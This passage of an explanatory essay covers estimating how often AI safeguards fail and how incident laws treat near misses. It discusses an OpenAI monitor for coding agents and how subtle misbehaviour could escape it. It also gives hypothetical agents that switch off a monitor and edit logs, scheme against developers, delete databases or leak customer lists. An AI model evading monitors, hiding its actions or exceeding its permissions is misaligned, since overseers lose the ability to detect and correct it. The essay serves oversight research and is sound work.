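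Audits of ordinary chatbot traffic are much less precise, because dangerous answers are rarer. Suppose a classifier has blocked 990 dangerous answers and allowed a million others. Auditors read 10,000 of the allowed ones and find two that are dangerous. The calculation is as follows:

- **Estimated leaks:** 2 in 10,000 is 200 in a million.
- **Estimated failure rate:** 200 ÷ (990 + 200) = 17%.
- **95% interval:** two in 10,000 is consistent with anything from 24 to 722 leaks in the million, so the failure rate is between 2% and 42%.

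The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is above the 1% that the company would calculate from ten leaks that people happened to notice. The auditors could narrow the interval by reading more of the answers that the classifier gave high scores, then weighting the results as with planted requests.

If the auditors use a model that wrongly flags even one harmless answer in 1,000, its false alarms will outnumber the real leaks, so a person should check everything it flags.

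### Estimating what two detectors both missed

A company can sometimes estimate how many events it missed without finding any of them. The method, called capture-recapture, needs two independent detectors. Suppose one detector finds 60 dangerous events and the other finds 50, with 30 found by both. The second detector found half of the first one's 60 events. If it finds half of all dangerous events, its 50 finds imply a total of about 100. The two detectors found 80 different events between them, which leaves an estimated 20 that both missed.

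The general formula for the number that both missed is b × c ÷ a, where a is the number found by both, b the number found only by the first, and c the number found only by the second. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses it to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses Chapman's formula, a version adjusted for small counts, to estimate how many infections two registers had both missed.

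The formula gives too low an answer if the detectors tend to notice the same events. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway, where a medical certificate is more likely to record a death at work as a work accident if the police and labor inspectors know about it. It also cites a warning that the independence of two sources cannot be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reports that specialists strongly recommend using at least three sources, so that each can help show how the others are related.

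Anthropic's tester study can be used to check the method directly because the researchers planted all 1,053 dangerous commands, so they knew the true total. Chapman's formula uses the overlap between what the testers and the classifier caught to estimate that both missed 35 commands, but they actually missed 110. The formula gives a total of 978 commands, with a 95% interval of 947 to 1,008, which does not contain the true total. The method would have put the classifier's miss rate at 4% instead of 11%.

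### A monitor that caught everything employees reported

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a model reads each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious cases to people. Over five months it read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation set off an alert of the highest severity.

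OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported through internal channels, along with others they had not reported. This suggests a miss rate of zero, and the capture-recapture formula gives the same result. If employees found nothing that the monitor missed, c is zero, so b × c ÷ a is also zero.

An invented example shows how wrong this could be. Suppose the agents misbehave 200 times, 40 times obviously and 160 times subtly. Employees report 20 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 40 obvious cases and 40 of the subtle ones.

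| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Missed by both | 0 | 120 | 120 |

The monitor flagged every case the employees reported, but it missed 120 of the 200 cases, or 60%. The formula estimates a total of 80, which would mean that the two detectors together missed none. Chapman's formula also gives 80, with a confidence interval of zero width, because the width is above zero only when each detector has found a case that the other missed. The interval therefore shows no uncertainty, even though the estimate is 120 cases too low.

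OpenAI's result is still evidence about cases that employees notice. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had caught them all, its miss rate on such cases would probably be below 14%. The additional cases it flagged show that employees overlook some misbehavior, which is a good reason to have a monitor, but they don't show how much the monitor misses.

The absence of top-severity alerts needs the same caution. If the monitor read 30 million sessions, the rule of three would put the rate of such events below one in ten million, provided that the monitor recognizes them all. If it recognizes only one in ten, the upper limit rises to one in a million. An agent scheming against its developers might also try to hide it, so the worst events could be the ones the monitor is least likely to recognize. Less than 0.1% of traffic is unmonitored, but that could still be almost 30,000 sessions,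 and they are mostly unusual or local setups rather than a random sample.

OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming. The monitor achieved a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledges that this test is easier than real use in several respects.

A better second detector would detect different things from both the employees and the monitor. For example, an automatic check could compare the files, permissions and network connections that each session changed with those the task required, without reading the agent's reasoning. If this check found 50 cases of misbehavior and the monitor had flagged 35 of them, the monitor's miss rate on those cases would be 30%, with an interval of 18% to 45%. OpenAI could then plant cases of the same kinds to see whether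 the monitor catches them after an update.

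## How AI incident definitions and reporting rules treat the two

To estimate how often a safeguard fails, an analyst needs to know which dangerous events it stopped and which caused no harm only because of luck. The main definitions of an AI incident put both in the same category, and the laws that require companies to report AI incidents mostly leave out both.

### Harm, near harm and hazards

In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system underlies the EU's AI Act, was considering a definition of a near miss that separated the two kinds of event. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* gives the working definition as an event in which an AI system almost causes harm but doesn't, "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures". Its example is a driverless car that fails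 to stop at an intersection but hurts no one. By that definition, the lethal painkiller answer that the man ignored was a near miss, and the nerve-agent answer that the classifier blocked was not.

The OECD's later definitions do not distinguish harm averted by a safeguard from harm averted by luck. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards, so an AI answer that could have killed someone would be a "serious hazard" whether a safeguard or luck prevented the death.

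The OECD's recommended report form doesn't separate harm averted by a safeguard from harm averted by luck. The form, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory item on severity ranges from hazard to disaster. The closest item to a question about safeguards is an optional one on actions taken, with choices such as prevention and mitigation. A company could enter a classifier's block there as prevention, but it could also enter a fix made a week after luck had averted harm.

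The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. An older field in the database recorded whether harm had occurred. Of 100 incidents, 41 were marked as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. If public reports often leave it unclear whether harm occurred, it would be even harder to tell from them whether a safeguard or luck prevented it.

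### What the laws require companies to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined these as any incident that "leads, might have led or might lead" to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The painkiller answer would probably have counted under that wording. The final Act covers only events that do lead to serious harm or to an infringement of fundamental-rights law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation still includes incidents that "might have led" to a death, so it counts a case where an insulin pump's software nearly gives a fatal dose, while the AI Act does not count a chatbot's nearly fatal advice.

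Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives its reporting deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the article's starting date as August 2, 2026, but an amendment has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

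Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office instead. Commitment 9 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out how. Again, they have to report only serious incidents, so neither the blocked answer nor the unused one qualifies. Under Measure 3.5, developers also monitor their models after release. A company could count its blocks and leaks as part of that work, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyze the data.

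California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The harm must reach a set scale: over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion.
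- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

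Only the deception clause applies when no harm has occurred. Suppose an agent switches off its monitor and edits the log to hide this. If the behavior is serious enough, the developer has to report it whether a second monitor caught the agent within a minute or an engineer happened to notice a month later. The second case, however, shows much more about the state of the developer's safeguards.

The table applies the definitions and laws to the two invented chatbot answers.

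| Definition or law | Nerve-agent answer, blocked by a classifier | Painkiller answer, ignored by the user |
|---|---|---|
| OECD working definition, 2023 | Not a near miss | Near miss |
| OECD definitions, 2024 | Serious hazard | Serious hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Incident, if someone publicly alleges a near harm | Incident, if someone publicly alleges a near harm |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No report | No report |
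| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No report | No report |

A law that requires reporting only after harm works badly when the developer can't see whether harm occurred. If a chatbot gives a user detailed help with a weapon, the company may find the conversation in its logs but never learn what the user did next, so it can't tell an incident from a lucky escape. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues for reporting before harm is confirmed when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. The proposal is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

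A 2023 Chinese regulation requires companies offering generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Because the trigger is content, the rule can cover an answer that nobody acted on.

### Near misses in cybersecurity

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, defines near misses to include both events that were prevented and events that didn't materialize. An AI agent's command to delete a database is the first kind if an engineer refuses it, and the second if it fails because the server is offline. A reporting form based on the directive could separate the two with a single tick box.

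Van Steen and colleagues, who work at Leiden University, illustrate their four categories of near miss with examples from cybersecurity. These are AI equivalents.

| What prevented the harm | By acting | By not acting |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An engineer refuses an agent's command to delete a database | A man ignores a chatbot's lethal painkiller advice |
| A system | A classifier blocks a nerve-agent answer | An agent tries to email a customer list to a stranger, but the mail account has expired |

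In these examples, the left column roughly corresponds to safeguards and the right column to luck. For example, in 2017, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the WannaCry ransomware was contacting an unregistered web address. He registered the address, and the ransomware stopped spreading. He acted deliberately, but the organizations he saved had not planned on his help.

Automatic blocks are the hardest case for AI companies to classify. Van Steen and colleagues count a block as a near miss only if the system that made it was the "final or near final barrier". They leave open how to distinguish a system working as expected from a near miss that reveals a new vulnerability.

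Suppose a chatbot has three layers: a check on the request, the model's own training to refuse, and a check on the answer. A block by the first check looks routine because two layers remain, while a block by the last check is a near miss because both earlier layers have failed. A company's software could apply this rule automatically, but if the two later layers would have missed the same request, the first check was in effect the final barrier. To find out, the company would have to re-run the request without the first check. A first-layer block can also be worth investigating if the request used an unfamiliar disguise and barely crossed the threshold for blocking.

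### The case for a single category

Wei and Heim count both harmful events and near misses as incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Pam Dixon and Heather Frase's proposal for standard report forms does the same. Neither the OECD's definition of a hazard nor the NIS2 definition of a near miss depends on what prevented the harm.

One reason to treat the two kinds alike is that regulators most need to know about potential harm. A model that writes working instructions for a nerve agent is dangerous whether a classifier prevented the attack or the user lost interest. Another reason is that companies would classify events in their own favor if the rules separated them. Wei and Heim cite a study of US states whose laws exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification rules. The exemption was for cases in which this safeguard had supposedly worked, but companies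 also failed to report breaches in which thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Carmakers under investigation by the US road-safety regulator took similar advantage of vague rules on which documents they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed or were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified. A company may also profit from presenting an event as a success. Van Steen and colleagues cite a study in which investors valued companies more highly after a near miss with ransomware than when there had been no attack.

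A single category for both kinds of event is easiest for the person filling in the form, who may not know what prevented the harm. It also removes the temptation to pick the more flattering label, but a company can still leave events out. If its classifier blocks 990 dangerous answers and misses ten that do no harm, the company can report only the 990, and a regulator who sees one total has no reason to suspect that the ten failures are missing.

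Even a complete total can only help a regulator learn which kinds of dangerous output occur, not whether anything reliable is stopping them.

### The case for separate entries

The two kinds of event need different repairs. After the painkiller answer, the chatbot's maker needs to add or fix a check on medical doses immediately, because the next user may take the pills. After the nerve-agent answer, the maker needs to find out how the request got past the model's training, but it has more time because the classifier is still in place. The OECD's 2023 working definition would have separated the two kinds of event by reserving the term "near miss" for harm averted by luck.

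Van Steen and colleagues also want different strategies for their four categories. They suggest starting with the active categories, because organizations can monitor and encourage an action more easily than the absence of one. That order is practical for a company building up its security team but poor for an AI developer, because it leaves the events in which every safeguard failed until last.

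A reporting form could distinguish harm averted by a safeguard from harm averted by luck with one extra question, "What stopped the harm?" The choices could be a named safeguard, a person who had no duty to check, chance, or unknown. The question would add little work to each report, though answering it carefully may take an investigation.

The encryption loophole shows how companies might credit a safeguard when luck averted the harm. To prevent this, a regulator could require companies to name the safeguard and provide the log entry in which it acted, and treat events without such an entry as luck until the company shows otherwise. For AI agents, an inspector would need more than the final command. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, and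 make them available to investigators. Its framework covers hazards as well as incidents.

The AI Act requires companies to keep logs of some systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify log fields for an agent's tool calls or for tasks it delegates to other agents, and that six months may be too short to recognize an attack that builds slowly. Without those fields, a company could say that its approval step stopped a command, and nobody could check whether a person had refused it or the tool had crashed.

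This is the best of the options for learning, because an engineer can count each safeguard's successes and failures, provided that the company reports both equally well.

### The case for publishing rates instead

A company could also leave working safeguards out of incident reports and publish figures on how well they perform. The main argument for this is that there would be too many blocks to review. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day and its classifier blocks 0.05% of them, the share that Anthropic's 2026 classifier flagged in live traffic. Spending one minute on each of the 50,000 daily blocks would take 833 hours, so a regulator would need more than 100 people to read one company's reports. Nearly all of the blocks would be false alarms, and the few leaked answers would be easy to overlook among them.

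Wei and Heim write that the reporting threshold should be low enough to capture incidents people can learn from, but not so low that reports inundate the system. Near misses already make up most reports in other fields. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm.

Rates also correct for growth in use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* explains that a raw count of incidents mixes how readily people report them, how widely people use the system and how often each use leads to harm. If a chatbot's users double, its blocks will roughly double too, even if the chatbot is no more dangerous.

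Companies can manipulate rates as well, as California's driverless-car reports showed. A company that publishes blocks per million requests can lower the figure by raising the classifier's threshold, which also lets more dangerous requests through. The share of planted dangerous requests that get past the safeguards is more useful, but a company can improve this figure too by planting easy ones. An outside tester who keeps some of the planted requests secret would make this harder.

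Gomez and colleagues propose acting on rates, as banks do when they monitor fraud losses against a baseline and raise an alarm if losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Their proposal is for continuing harms, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, but it would suit safeguards too. A developer whose classifier normally misses 1% of planted requests could be required to notify the regulator if the figure reached 3%. The regulator would then receive one report when the safeguard began to fail, rather than a report for every request it blocked.

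A rate leaves out the details of individual events, though. If an agent gets past four safeguards and the fifth stops it, the rate for the fifth safeguard hardly changes, but engineers at other companies would want to know how the agent got past the first four. So a system based on rates still needs individual reports of the most serious catches.

Gomez and colleagues tested a filter that uses eight criteria to sort events into those that need an international response, those that deserve an alert and those to discard. A near miss gets an alert if it revealed a type of failure that affects other systems or countries. Of the ten incidents they tried, an exposed database on a platform for AI agents got an alert because the potential harm was much greater than the actual harm. The filter discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, though they label the plot a near miss. Because the filter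 is for international response, a national regulator or the developer would need a lower threshold.

### Who would report, and to whom

Many industries require reports of severe harm but collect reports of near misses through voluntary systems. Wei and Heim, who studied nine US industries, explain that a system for learning needs a different design from one for holding companies responsible. A pilot who expects a fine for reporting a mistake will keep quiet. Participants in the OECD's workshops worried that mandatory reporting would discourage companies from disclosing near misses.

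The best-known voluntary system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs although the FAA regulates aviation. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, while the chatbot in the example above would generate that many blocks in 40 days.

The same design did not transfer well to railways. NASA also runs a confidential system for close calls on US railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left. Wei and Heim doubt it would be easy to copy in AI, where competition makes developers reluctant to share information and there are almost no labor unions to help run it. Banking and aviation also have formal international rules on near misses. Gomez and colleagues cite the Basel II banking standards, which treat near-miss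 data as an input to risk management, and ICAO's rules on investigating aviation near misses without assigning blame.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

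A purely voluntary reporting system for AI would probably collect too many intercepted events and too few lucky escapes. A company has a reason to describe an attack that its classifier stopped, but little reason to volunteer that a recipe for a nerve agent reached a user. Voluntary reports could work for most near misses, but companies should be legally required to report the most dangerous leaks, even without proof of harm. California's deception clause is a precedent, and a similar clause could require a report whenever a model gives a user detailed help with a chemical or biological weapon, even if the company doesn't know what the user did with it.
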